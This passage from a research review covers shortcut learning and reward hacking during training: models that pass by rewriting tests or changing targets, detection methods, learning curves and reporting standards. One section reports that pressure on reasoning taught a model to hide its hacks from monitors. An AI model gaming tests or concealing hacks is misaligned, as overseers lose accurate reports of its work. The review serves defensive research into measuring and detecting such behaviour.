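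In full-batch training, each example's payoff depends on the whole population, so examples using the intended strategy always do worse when they are in the minority. Li and colleagues prove that the population then ends up on the shortcut. With small random batches, examples using the intended strategy sometimes land in the same batch and do well there. Li and colleagues also prove that the population then eventually adopts the intended strategy if the training set is large enough.

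These theorems rest on strong assumptions:

- The network already has separate parts for the shortcut and the intended feature.
- Every example uses one of exactly two strategies, and the directions of their gradients stay fixed relative to the weight updates.
- The loss is squared error, not the cross-entropy that most classifiers use.
- In the theorem for small batches, the intended strategy already pays more when everyone adopts it.
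- The batches divide up "effective" examples, weighted by their errors, and not the actual training examples. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this matches real batches only approximately.

The results also describe the limit of unlimited training time, so they don't predict when a network would change over.

Some direct evidence supports the first assumption. In a trained network with 32 neurons in its last hidden layer, Li and colleagues found three neurons that encoded the digit class and a different one that encoded colour. Qiu and colleagues had earlier found a similar separation.

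The experimental evidence on batch size is modest. Full-batch training and batches of 128 both reached 100% training accuracy, and they scored 97.10% and 98.06%, respectively, on test data with the same bias as the training data. If all the errors were on conflicting images, accuracy on those images would be 71% and 81%. That difference would be meaningful, but scores on biased test data can't confirm it. The gradients of individual examples provide more direct evidence. They still grouped the images by colour after full-batch training, but by digit class after small-batch training.

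Batch size also changes the number of steps in an epoch. With 60,000 images, batches of 128 give 469 steps, while full-batch training gives one. A fair comparison would need to account for the number of steps and the learning rate, since both affect how far the weights move.

The noise result has a simpler explanation, which is that noise gives a network more ways to memorise the conflicting images. This removes most of the pressure to learn the digit. The mathematical model represents this as a factor that gradually weakens learning of both features, which limits how well the network learns the later one.

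### Which language models learn to hack?

Language models from different families can also respond differently to the same reward. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion weights. In each problem, the model has to reach a target using every given number once, such as making 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10.

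The model receives two program files, one for its solution and one that tests the solution, and returns edited versions of both. It earns the reward if the returned test passes. Unlike the option-A reward, this one has a flaw to exploit, because the model can succeed without solving the problem, either by changing the target or by rewriting the test so that it always passes. The researchers checked each answer against the original problem and counted it as a hack if it passed the returned test without solving that problem.

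When the researchers applied GRPO directly, only two of the eight models learned to hack: Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which is specialised for programming. The other six got better at the actual task. Size does not explain the split, because Qwen2.5-3B hacked and the standard 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model did not.

The researchers then added a common preparatory stage, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the returned test. Hacks also pass this test, so the filter could not remove them. Roughly 190 of the remaining solutions (about 1.2%) were hacks that o4-mini had produced without being asked.

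After this stage, several previously safe models learned to hack during GRPO. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached hacking rates of 80–90% during training. Llama 3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1-8B stayed near zero.

Qwen2.5-7B's hacking depended largely on the hacked solutions in the imitation stage. In a control experiment, the researchers removed those solutions before that stage, and the model hardly hacked at all during the same GRPO training and solved about 78% of the problems. A likely reason is that imitating hacked solutions gives GRPO hacks to reinforce from the start. With 32 problems per step and eight answers to each, a model that hacked 1.2% of the time would produce at least one hack in 95% of steps.

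The imitation stage may also affect which hack a model uses. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to hack through GRPO alone, changed the target instead. In the example above, it failed to make 57, got 175 from 96 + 83 + 6 − 10, and changed the target to match.

Resistance to one flaw does not predict resistance to another. Llama 3.1-8B stayed near zero here but collapsed under the option-A reward, while the larger Qwen2.5 models did roughly the reverse. Every model already chooses A some of the time, so none has to discover that behavior, but a model may almost never try editing a test file. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in earlier training protected Llama 3.1-8B, but they did not test this.

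Comparisons by size are less reliable. The researchers updated all the weights of the 3- and 4-billion-weight models. For the larger models, they used *LoRA*, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The smaller models' lower hacking rates after the imitation stage could therefore reflect the training method. This doesn't affect the contrast between Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, because both were trained with LoRA.

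### How the share of hacked examples affects speed

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the smaller models had seen too few hacks. They prepared three imitation sets of 2,000 solutions each, containing 5%, 10% and 20% hacks, and then gave each model the same GRPO training.

All three versions of Llama 3.2-3B ended with a hacking rate of about 80%, but those that had seen a larger share of hacks got there sooner. Testing only the final checkpoints would have missed this effect. In the other two models, the final rates also differed. With the smallest share of hacks, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%, while the versions with larger shares reached 45–52%.

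The share of hacks seems to matter more than their number. Llama 3.2-3B stayed below 20% after training on 15,599 solutions that included about 190 hacks, but reached about 80% after training on 2,000 solutions that included 100. The larger set also contained about eight times as many honest solutions, which may have made the model better at the task and left it with less to gain from hacking.

The 20% set needed 400 hacks, more than twice as many as the original data contained, and the paper does not explain where the others came from. If the researchers repeated examples, the sets differed in variety as well as in the share of hacks. The paper also shows only one curve for each condition. In the SimHack experiments, onset varied considerably between repeated runs and with problem order, so small timing differences between the 10% and 20% versions could be due to chance.

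## Can shortcut learning be detected without unbiased data?

Developers who don't know which shortcut to look for can't build test data that excludes it, and training accuracy rises whichever feature the model learns. Several methods therefore look for signs of shortcut learning in the training run. Some work in controlled tests, but nearly all need unbiased data or some knowledge of the shortcut at some stage.

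### Good scores on biased data

Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so a drain in a chest X-ray is a strong clue to the diagnosis. Murali and colleagues trained a network to detect collapsed lungs and measured its AUC, the chance that it gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. The AUC was 0.94 for collapsed-lung patients with a drain and 0.74 for those without one, with both groups compared against the same healthy patients. An earlier study cited in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) had found a similar gap, 0.940 against 0.770. Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed, so the network did worse on the patients who still needed a diagnosis. An overall AUC would not have shown this gap, and Murali and colleagues could measure it only after obtaining labels for the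 drains.

Validation data may contain no examples in which the shortcut and the correct label conflict. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) describes a set of X-rays in which every picture of an enlarged heart used one viewing direction and every picture of a healthy patient used the other. This held for all 275 training images and 48 validation images (ρ = 1). The researchers kept the checkpoint with the best validation AUC, but a network could have achieved a perfect AUC by recognising only the viewing direction. Conflicting images appeared only in the test set.

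### Forecasting the damage from the training record

In an early attempt to monitor shortcut learning, Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022, *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*) trained networks to separate odd from even digits after adding a small white patch to every even one. They tracked *mutual information*, which here measures how much can be learned about the image from the network's internal values. Mutual information rose at first, then fell sharply as the network switched to the patch, which requires very little information about the rest of the image. From about that point, the loss on digits without the patch went up. Training accuracy was high with or without the shortcut. But their method of calculating mutual information works only for idealised networks of infinite width, and the fall was much smaller when only some of the even digits had the patch.

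Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, used quantities that any training program can record. The task was to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and a coloured pixel in the corner of every training image always indicated the correct label (ρ = 1). Monin trained a very small convolutional network many times, each with a different seed and for up to 12,000 steps (ten epochs). The same network could reach 95% accuracy when trained on images without the pixel.

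After every step, Monin compared accuracy on images with and without the pixel. In many runs, both rose together for some time before accuracy without the pixel collapsed. In these runs, the network learned something about the digits first and began relying on the shortcut later, which is the reverse of the usual order. A single pixel may be hard for such a network to pick up at first.

Monin counts a run as degraded from the first step at which the two accuracies differ by more than 5 points, provided that they also do so in at least 81 of the next 90 steps. This rules out brief dips. At any step, the predictor has to forecast whether degradation will begin within the next 200 steps. It has no access to accuracy on images without the pixel. Its inputs are nine quantities from the biased training run:

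- the loss and the accuracy on the current batch
- the size of the gradient and the size of the weights
- how far the weights have moved since the previous step and since the start
- the network's average confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its chosen class, and its confidence on the examples it gets right
- the entropy of its predictions, which is highest when both classes get the same probability

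The predictor uses each quantity's current value and its average, standard deviation and slope over the last 100 steps, 36 numbers in all. It is a logistic regression, so it multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. It gives a warning when the probability is above 50%.

Monin tested the predictor on equal numbers of 100-step windows from shortly before degradation and from earlier in the same runs, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows the range of scores across three groups of convolutional runs not used to fit the predictor, and its score on a small fully connected network without refitting.

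| Inputs to the predictor | Accuracy, convolutional | Accuracy, fully connected | False warnings in convolutional runs that never degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine quantities, all four summaries | 71–74% | 58% | 3% |
| All nine, average only | 70–71% | 61% | 9–13% |
| All nine, current value only | 61–63% | – | 75–82% |
| All except loss and accuracy | 67–71% | – | – |
| Confidence and entropy only | 64–67% | 65% | – |
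| Weights and gradients only | 63–67% | 38% | – |
| Training step only | 50% | 50% | – |

Recent history helps the predictor mainly by reducing false warnings. With current values alone, it gave a warning in at least three-quarters of the windows from healthy runs, which would make it useless as an alarm. With the full history, the rate fell to about 3%. Healthy runs last the full 12,000 steps, so 3% still means about 350 steps with a warning in each run. These rates also come from few healthy runs in two of the three groups, 6 in one and 10 in the other.

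The full predictor did only slightly better than guessing on the other architecture, and the version based on weights and gradients did worse than guessing. Confidence and entropy transferred better, probably because they mean the same thing in any classifier, while the size of weights and gradients depends on how the network is built. None of the fully connected runs stayed healthy, so the rate of false warnings there is unknown.

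Monin excluded runs that degraded within the first 500 steps, because they were too short to supply the windows. Developers would need the fastest warning in these runs. Of the remaining convolutional runs, only 40–45% were long enough to have a window 800 steps before degradation. More than half must therefore have degraded by about step 900, before the end of the first epoch.

The equal split of windows also makes the predictor look more useful than it would be in practice. Suppose a run degrades at step 3,000. Only about 200 of the 2,900 windows before that point should trigger a warning. If the predictor classified 74% of each kind correctly, it would give about 150 correct warnings and 700 false ones. The number of false warnings may be lower, because the predictor might make fewer mistakes far from the degradation.

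Fitting the predictor requires earlier runs with measured unbiased accuracy, much as the simulator for reward hacking needed reference runs. How much the predictor reduces the need for unbiased data in later projects depends on how well it transfers to them. Monin tested only one small task with a perfect shortcut and makes no claim about larger models or weaker correlations.

### How deep in the network the answer forms

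Murali and colleagues looked for signs of shortcuts inside the network. Early layers tend to learn easy features and settle first, so the researchers reasoned that a harmful shortcut should show up in those layers early in training. They measured *prediction depth*, which Baldock and colleagues introduced in 2021. At each layer, researchers compare the network's internal values for an image with its values for training images, then take the most common label among the most similar ones. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which that label no longer changes.

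In one test, a network classified images of Japanese characters in which the position of a white patch indicated the class. The average prediction depth was 1.06 with the patch and 5.25 without it. The network trained with patches scored about 8% on the original characters, compared with about 98% for a network trained without patches.

After one epoch, the distribution of prediction depths across images in the collapsed-lung network already had peaks at layers 4 and 40, and these peaks hardly changed afterwards. Heat maps of the regions that mattered at the early layers highlighted drains and irrelevant marks. Networks trained on other biased datasets showed an early peak by the second epoch. Accuracy and AUC curves showed no such early sign.

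An early peak shows that a feature is easy, but an easy feature can be the intended one. For example, ordinary handwritten zeros and ones have an average prediction depth of only 2.2, and their shape is the intended feature. The early peaks in the X-ray network are suspicious because radiologists find the diagnosis hard. The method therefore relies on an expert's expectation of how hard the task should be instead of unbiased data, and someone still has to inspect the heat maps to find the shortcut.

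### Comparing early and late explanations

In *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) looked for individual training examples that encourage a shortcut. They used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a language model's answer. For each example, they compared the estimates after the first epoch with those from the finished model. If the answer and the words that mattered were the same both times, they treated the example as a likely shortcut case, because models usually learn shortcuts early.

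They combined this with a second sign, whether either of the two most important words was among the 5% of words most strongly tied to a label in the training data. This was true of 51.3% of the MNLI sentence pairs. The figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because these words include punctuation and common words such as "not", which make up far more than 5% of ordinary text.

A stable explanation can also mean that the model learned the intended feature early. The training schedule further complicates the comparison between early and late explanations. Du and colleagues kept BERT's own weights fixed during the first epoch and trained only the classifier on top, so the comparison partly reflects the start of BERT's own training.

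Explanations have more general weaknesses too. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) notes that models may use features people can't notice, and that heat maps can fail basic checks or change after tiny edits to the image. Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy, a tool that groups images with similar heat maps so that a person can label a whole group at once. It worked poorly on complex features and on very rare conflicting examples, which are also the hardest to find by hand.

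### Probes in small language models

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers fit to a model's internal values to find out what information those values contain. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) fitted two probes at every layer after each tenth of training, one for the correct answer and one for the shortcut. Each probe defines a direction in the space of internal values, and Singh measured how closely the two directions line up, from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (parallel).

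Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B were trained to classify short texts as positive or negative. In one version, 99% of the training texts were in capitals if negative and in lower case if positive. Accuracy on unaltered texts was 49.0% for Llama and 60.2% for Gemma, but over 90% for both when they were trained without the shortcut. The alignment between the probes rose early and stayed high.

In another version, the texts began with a speaker number that matched the label. Probes detected this shortcut almost perfectly, but its direction was less aligned with the task's, and Gemma still scored 84.2%. Singh concludes that a shortcut does harm when the two directions align, not merely when the model represents the shortcut.

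The results support this only partly. With the speaker numbers, Llama scored 30 points lower on unaltered texts than on texts with the shortcut. With word overlap in MNLI, a natural shortcut, the gap was only 15 points. Yet the alignment was similar for both shortcuts, at roughly 0.09 to 0.15. Singh also penalized alignment during training, which improved unbiased accuracy where alignment had been high. The gain was exactly 10.0 points in all four of these cases, which would be an unlikely coincidence, so the experiment needs repeating.

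The method requires a known shortcut and a balanced set of examples for fitting the probes. Singh used 100 such examples in the tasks with altered texts. A developer with 100 unbiased examples could instead measure accuracy on them. The standard error would be at most 5 points, so a fall of 40 points would be obvious.

### Individual examples that lag behind

In *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026) recorded the probability that a network gave to the correct label for each test chest X-ray at every training epoch. They then plotted each X-ray's average probability against its variability. Images that the network learns easily have a high average and low variability.

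The X-rays came from two scanners. In the training data, 270 of 43,047 images from the Philips scanner showed a collapsed lung, compared with 36 of 43,413 from the Imaging Dynamics scanner, so the type of scanner was a clue. Three test images of collapsed lungs stood out for their low average, and all three came from the Imaging Dynamics scanner. Even a network trained only on Philips images classified these three better. This suggests that the network trained on both scanners' images had learned to treat the Imaging Dynamics scanner as a sign of health.

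This approach can work on ordinary biased test data, but someone has to find out what the outlying images have in common. Here, the dataset recorded which scanner took each image. All three patients were also men, so the researchers used further training runs to rule out sex as the explanation. Three images is a very small sample, but the network also treated the two scanners differently among the healthy patients, who were far more numerous.

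### Using an early model's mistakes

If developers knew which training examples conflict with the shortcut, they could give those examples more weight. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a way to guess:

1. Train a model as usual for a limited number of epochs and list the training examples it gets wrong. If the model has learned the shortcut but has not yet memorised the exceptions, many of these will be conflicting examples.
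2. Train a second model on all the data, but repeat each listed example a set number of times in every epoch.

On Waterbirds, the list included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. They made up 19.1% of the list but only 1.2% of the training set. The published figures imply that about half of the list was waterbirds on water, which are aligned examples. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first model got these wrong because waterbirds are the rarer class. Repeating them still helped, since removing them from the list lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. The list is therefore useful for training, but it does not reliably identify conflicting examples.

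The method needs no group labels for the training data, but needs them for the validation data to choose the length of the first stage and the number of repeats. The table shows worst-group accuracy with and without the validation labels.

| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, tuned on worst-group accuracy | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| Just Train Twice, tuned on worst-group accuracy | 86.7% | 81.1% |
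| Just Train Twice, tuned on average accuracy | 62.5% | 40.6% |
| Training with group labels | 91.4% | 88.9% |

Just Train Twice did worse when tuned without group labels than ordinary training did when tuned with them. The labelled set can be small, though. On Waterbirds, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.9% with 119 labelled validation images, but only 76.0% with half as many. It also worked well there when the first stage lasted 40 to 60 epochs, and worse when that stage was much shorter or longer.

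A very strong shortcut can leave the first model with too few mistakes for the second stage to use. In Singh's experiment with capital letters, Llama made only 7 errors on 10,000 training examples. After the second stage, it scored 67.9% on unaltered texts, slightly below the 69.6% it scored with ordinary training.

### When the early mistakes point to the wrong examples

Just Train Twice also needs a point in training when the model relies on the shortcut much more than on the intended feature. There may be no such point in the staircase tasks of Qiu and colleagues, where the network learns both together.

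Suppose a training set has 900 aligned and 100 conflicting examples. An early model that has learned almost only the shortcut might get 18 aligned and 90 conflicting examples wrong. Its 108 mistakes include most of the conflicting examples and few aligned ones. A model that has learned some of each feature might get 135 aligned and 55 conflicting examples wrong. Most of its 190 mistakes are aligned examples that are merely difficult, and nearly half of the conflicting examples are not among them.

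Qiu and colleagues measured this with the *Jaccard score*, the number of examples two sets share divided by the number in either set. The score is 0.76 for the first model in this example and 0.23 for the second. They tested Just Train Twice and a related method on a hard staircase task and on stacked photographs, with cats or dogs as the intended feature and trucks or cars as the shortcut. No matter when they stopped training the first model, the score stayed below 0.5. With the best list they could get, the second stage reached a worst-group accuracy of only 42% on the staircase and 53% on the photographs, which was no improvement.

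A list can still help when its score is below 0.5. Liu and colleagues' Waterbirds figures imply a score of only about 0.3 when both kinds of conflicting image are counted, yet worst-group accuracy rose by 14 points. The list contained most of the waterbirds on land, the group that ordinary training handled worst. A developer without group labels can't calculate the score, and so can't tell in advance whether the list will help.

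*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) identifies conflicting examples after the first model has finished training, which avoids the problem of choosing when to stop. The method flags about twice as many examples as it should, but retraining with the flagged groups raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%. The only test used one seed and a dataset in which the background is much easier to learn than the bird, so it is unknown whether the method works when a network learns both features together.

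## What does a final score miss, and what does a learning curve add?

Developers who have unbiased data still need to decide what to measure with it and how often. Mishra and colleagues argue that a final accuracy score is not enough for a model trained on a biased reward. They propose measuring more things, such as the A rate, and tracking them throughout training. The reasons for these two proposals differ, and a study can adopt one without the other.

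### The argument, premise by premise

1. More than one rule fits the training data, so the training reward and ordinary validation accuracy can't show which rule a model learned.
2. Unbiased accuracy combines the model's ability to do the task with its use of the shortcut, so different mixtures can give the same score.
3. Shortcut use changes during training, at times that vary between runs and settings.
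4. Some decisions depend on those changes, such as when to stop, which checkpoint to keep and which training method to prefer.

Ambiguous training data and mixed accuracy scores are reasons to measure more things, but only once, at the end of training. Measuring over time is worthwhile only if shortcut use changes during training and someone can act on the change. Mishra and colleagues write that a single final score doesn't show whether a model learned a shortcut or how quickly it appeared. A final A rate is enough to show whether the model learned the shortcut, so a learning curve is needed only to show when.

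A curve doesn't help if it plots the wrong measure. Murali and colleagues trained networks on pictures with a handwritten digit, the intended feature, in the bottom half and a Japanese character in the top half. For one of the two classes, the top half also had a white patch. Over four runs, accuracy on held-out pictures of the same kind was 99.97% (± 0.04 points). With the top half blanked out, it was 68.78% (± 20 points). Ordinary validation curves would have climbed to almost the same score in all four runs, although the networks differed greatly in how well they could use the digit.

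### More measurements of the finished model

Even a set of final benchmarks can miss a shortcut if none of them tests for it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the language model Qwen3-4B on open-ended tasks. Another language model, the judge, scored each answer against a rubric (a list of criteria). A second judge added 0.5 to the score if the answer had one chosen feature: particular words, a fixed layout, a blessing, or praise for the answer itself. Unlike the option-A reward, this bonus is a real flaw in the reward, and the researchers could compare scores with and without it.

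Wang and colleagues trained one model to follow instructions with a bonus for self-praise and another without the bonus. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the model trained with the bonus scored 23.7 and the other scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers to general questions, the model trained with the bonus scored 10.5 and the other scored 8.5. A developer who looked only at Arena-Hard would have seen no sign of a problem and kept the model that had learned to praise itself. They suggest that this model's answers happened to suit the Arena-Hard judge's preferences. The 2-point advantage could also be chance.

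### Separating competence from shortcut use

Unbiased accuracy and the shortcut rate can together give an estimate of how well a model could still do the task. In the option-A experiment, suppose that a share *q* of the model's answers follow the shortcut and that the model solves the remaining questions with accuracy *c*. With four options and a balanced answer key:

- accuracy = *q*/4 + (1 − *q*)*c*
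- A rate = *q* + (1 − *q*)/4

After biased training, Llama 3.1-8B had an accuracy of 0.31 and an A rate of 0.94. The second formula gives *q* = (0.94 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.92. Shortcut answers are right a quarter of the time, so they contribute 0.23 to the accuracy. The other 0.08 must come from the 8% of answers that don't follow the shortcut, so *c* = 1.

This score gives only a rough estimate of *c*, the share of problems the model solves when it ignores the shortcut. The test had only 135 questions, so the standard error of the accuracy is √(0.31 × 0.69/135), or about 0.04. To find *c*, we divide by 1 − *q*, which is 0.08, so the standard error of *c* is about 0.5. The estimate is *c* = 1, which would make this model better than the control model, but a model with no ability at all (*c* = 0) would have an expected accuracy of 0.23, only two standard errors below the measured score.

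The table repeats the calculation for other models and for an invented earlier checkpoint. The standard errors are calculated as if *q* were known, so the real uncertainty is larger in most cases.

| Model | Accuracy | A rate | *q* | *c* | Standard error of *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, control | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, biased | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
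| Qwen2.5-1.5B, control | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, biased | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 2.8 |
| Invented earlier checkpoint | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.07 |

The standard error of *c* for the biased Qwen model is nearly three times the possible range of *c*, so the model's final scores contain almost no information about competence. The earlier checkpoint is much more informative because 60% of its answers don't follow the shortcut. A developer would need about 70 test questions at that checkpoint to reduce the standard error to 0.1, but about 3,300 for the final Llama model.

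The earlier checkpoint shows the model's competence at that point in training, but this competence may have changed by the end. If *c* stays near 0.8 over several checkpoints while *q* rises, this suggests that the model is learning to override its ability rather than losing it. If *c* falls as *q* rises, the model may be losing the ability too.

The estimate also depends on how many answers in the key are A. A random key for 135 questions contains about 34 As, give or take 5. If it contained 39, the same two scores would give a *c* of 0.54 instead of 1. Counting the As in the key removes this source of error. So does using only the questions whose answer is not A. A shortcut answer to these is always wrong, so accuracy on them is (1 − *q*)*c*. The Llama model would still get only about eight of these questions right, which leaves a standard error of about 0.34 in *c*.

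The formulas also assume that answers not following the shortcut are spread evenly over the four letters. If a model already mildly prefers A, *q* includes that preference, which might explain the 0.11 in the Qwen control. That value is only two standard errors above zero, so it could also be due to chance. And *c* applies only to the questions on which the model ignores the shortcut. If those are mostly easy questions, *c* overstates the model's competence on the whole test.

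The models' written reasoning provides a check. For the biased Llama model, the judge found correct reasoning with a wrong letter in 29.1% of all answers. Since 69% of the answers were wrong, the reasoning was correct in about 42% of the wrong ones, or 23% by the stricter numeric check. If the model could still solve every problem, that share should have been much higher. The model may have lost some of its ability, or it may have ignored the shortcut mainly on easier questions. Averaging over seeds can mislead in a similar way. If two runs always chose A and a third followed the shortcut 76% of the time, the average *q* would be 0.92, and *c* would describe only the third run.

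### What requires a curve

A model's final scores don't show when it started using a shortcut. In six runs with the same model and the same size of bonus, Wang and colleagues found that shortcut use began anywhere from step 68 to step 478.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Onset, instruction following | Onset, health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Blessing | None seen | 68 |
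| Fixed layout | 301 | None seen |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |

A developer who tested these models only at step 200 would have caught three of the six shortcuts and considered the other models safe. The two runs without an onset may not be safe either, since the researchers suspect the model needed more training to discover those features.

Wang and colleagues compared how often each feature appeared in good and in poor answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. On both tasks, features more closely associated with good answers in those steps had earlier onsets. Their explanation is that training reinforces a feature along with the good answers that contain it. Six runs are too few to establish this, especially since onset can vary a lot between seeds.

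Shortcuts also differ in how quickly they spread after onset. In most of the runs, use of the shortcut rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The fixed layout spread much more slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers. The researchers think this is because the layout was hard for the model to produce. When asked directly, the model produced it in only 66% of attempts, compared with 95–100% for the other features. A model that adopts a shortcut early but slowly can therefore end with the same shortcut rate as one that adopts it later but faster.

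A final score also can't show whether shortcut use was still changing. Testing Li and colleagues' coloured-digit network early and late in the same run would have led to opposite conclusions, and some of Chou and Hoang's transformers learned the intended rule and then lost it. If two runs both end with a raised shortcut rate, but the rate is falling in one and rising in the other, it makes sense to continue the first and stop the second.

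The last checkpoint also can't show whether an earlier one was better, as it was for the CelebA networks whose worst-group accuracy collapsed. In their programming experiments, Deng and colleagues measured the share of honest, correct solutions before the onset of hacking, as if they had stopped each run there. The four problem orderings they chose with their simulator scored 4.7% higher on this measure, in relative terms, than the four standard orderings. A comparison at the end of training would have mixed the quality of the honest solutions with how long each model had spent hacking.

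Curves can also help developers choose settings for the next run. Deng and colleagues found that starting with the easiest problems led to earlier hacking than many other orderings did. They suggest that this ordering leaves the hard problems until late in training, when correct solutions are rarer and compete less with hacks. In the environment that showed example tests in the prompt, answers that passed only those tests were at first fairly often ordinary wrong solutions, and much less often had the expected outputs written into the code. The rarer behaviour eventually dominated, so developers who measured only at the start would have focused on the wrong one.

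Models with the same final score can differ in ways that matter to someone choosing a training method. All the networks that Park and colleagues trained on strongly textured photographs ended up relying on texture, although some had barely used it before that stage. The learning curve shows that the early training helped until these photographs were introduced, which can't be seen from the final scores. Khalifa and colleagues likewise found models that reached the same hacking rate at different speeds.

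Learning curves can show that two networks learned differently without showing why. Sourget and colleagues trained networks on several mixtures of altered handwritten digits and found small differences in final AUC but visible differences in how the networks learned. They saw no clear relationship between these learning patterns and their measures of how diverse the training data were.

### Does only the deployed model matter?

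A fixed model's training history is largely irrelevant to the decision about whether to release it. Users deal only with the finished model, and its weights determine its behaviour, so a thorough set of final tests is more useful than a record of its training.

But real tests cover only part of what a model can do, and its training history can help developers decide what else to test. For example, some of the option-A models that had further training on shuffled answers looked repaired on maths questions but still chose A on most questions from other subjects. Someone who saw only the final maths scores would have had no particular reason to check for that preference elsewhere, but knowing that the A rate had once passed 90% would have given them a very good reason to check.

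Learning curves also help when developers train a released model further or use it as the starting point for another, as they often do, because the curves show whether shortcut use was rising. Researchers who compare training methods have a stronger reason to report curves, since they want to know how a method behaves in general and not only how one model turned out.

### Noisy curves and unknown shortcuts

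Learning curves go up and down by chance, and two people may put the onset at different steps on the same curve. Wang and colleagues therefore fixed a rule in advance. They smoothed two curves: the gap between the scores with and without the bonus, and the share of high-scoring answers that contained the shortcut. They set 12 pairs of thresholds, and for each pair they found the first step at which both curves had reached their thresholds. They reported the most common of these 12 steps as the onset, and used the earliest and latest to give an interval.

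For particular words in health answers, the interval ran only from step 91 to step 95. For the fixed layout, it ran from step 301 to step 443, because the model adopted the layout too gradually for any single step to mark the start. The interval shows how much the onset depends on the thresholds, but it doesn't include variation between seeds, which can only be measured with repeated runs.

A more serious difficulty is that developers can't plot the use of a shortcut they don't know about. They can't measure its final rate either, so this is not a reason to prefer evaluating only the final model. Forecasting from ordinary training measurements, as Monin tried, requires unbiased data from earlier runs but not during a new run.

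Saved checkpoints can help find an unknown shortcut. Wang and colleagues gave a language-model agent the prompts, answers, rubrics and scores from each run, but not the bonus or the name of the feature that earned it. The agent compared early answers with late ones, guessed what had changed, measured how common the change was, and narrowed down when it began. In its best version, it found an onset in all six runs. Five of its estimates were within 16 steps of the reference, and the other was 82 steps away but still inside that run's wide interval. Monitors that read each training step separately found nothing in three of the six runs. Self-praise or a blessing can look harmless in a single answer and become suspicious only when it is absent from earlier answers and present in most later ones.

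All six runs contained hacking, so these results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. They also come from planted features, which may be easier to spot than accidental ones. Saving checkpoints also helps without any detector, because if someone discovers a shortcut after release, the developer can use them to measure when it began.

### When training changes what a measure detects

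Comparing checkpoints assumes that a measure means the same thing at each one. Training can break this assumption, particularly if the measure relies on what a model writes about its own behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example from a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning.

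*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from a training run that put pressure on the model's reasoning. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model mentioned hacking about as often throughout, which suggests that the pressure caused the change.

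Suppose a monitor counts a hack only if the model mentions it, and the number of hacks rises by the same 26%, from 100 to 126. The monitor would count 89 hacks at the start and 80 at the end, so its curve would fall by about 10% even though hacking increased. A curve based on the frequency of hacking terms would fall even further, by 61%. A learning curve like these can be more misleading than a single final score, because it appears to show improvement.

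A safer measure is based on what the model did and does not affect the reward. Deng and colleagues labelled hacks by running the submitted code and its tests, and did not use the labels in training. They warn that putting a hack detector into the reward can teach a model to hide its hacks from it. When no check on outcomes is available, developers can test the monitor itself by having people examine hacks from an early and a late checkpoint. With 100 hacks from each, the standard errors would be about 3 and 5 points, small enough to detect a rise like the one from 11.2% to 36.4%.

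### A minimal reporting protocol

The following list is a reasonable minimum for a study that trains on data with a known or suspected shortcut:

- *Measures.* Report unbiased accuracy, accuracy on conflicting examples and the shortcut rate, and plot them beside the training reward or biased validation accuracy. If a language model writes out its reasoning, check on a sample of answers whether the reasoning and the final choice agree. If a monitor or judge supplies any of the measures, have people check its decisions at an early and a late checkpoint.
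- *Checkpoints.* Test the model before training, several times in the first tenth of the run, and then at even intervals to the end. Use the same questions each time, so that differences between checkpoints don't come from differences between questions.
- *Seeds.* Plot every run as its own line. Five runs are a bare minimum and are too few for comparing onset times, since Deng and colleagues found that two groups of five often differed by a quarter or more.
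- *Onset.* State the threshold and how long the curve has to stay above it, and give the range of onsets under other reasonable thresholds. If a run never reaches the threshold, report "not reached by step 400", for example, rather than recording the last step as its onset.
- *Final values.* Give the scores of the last checkpoint and of the selected one, and the rule used for the selection.
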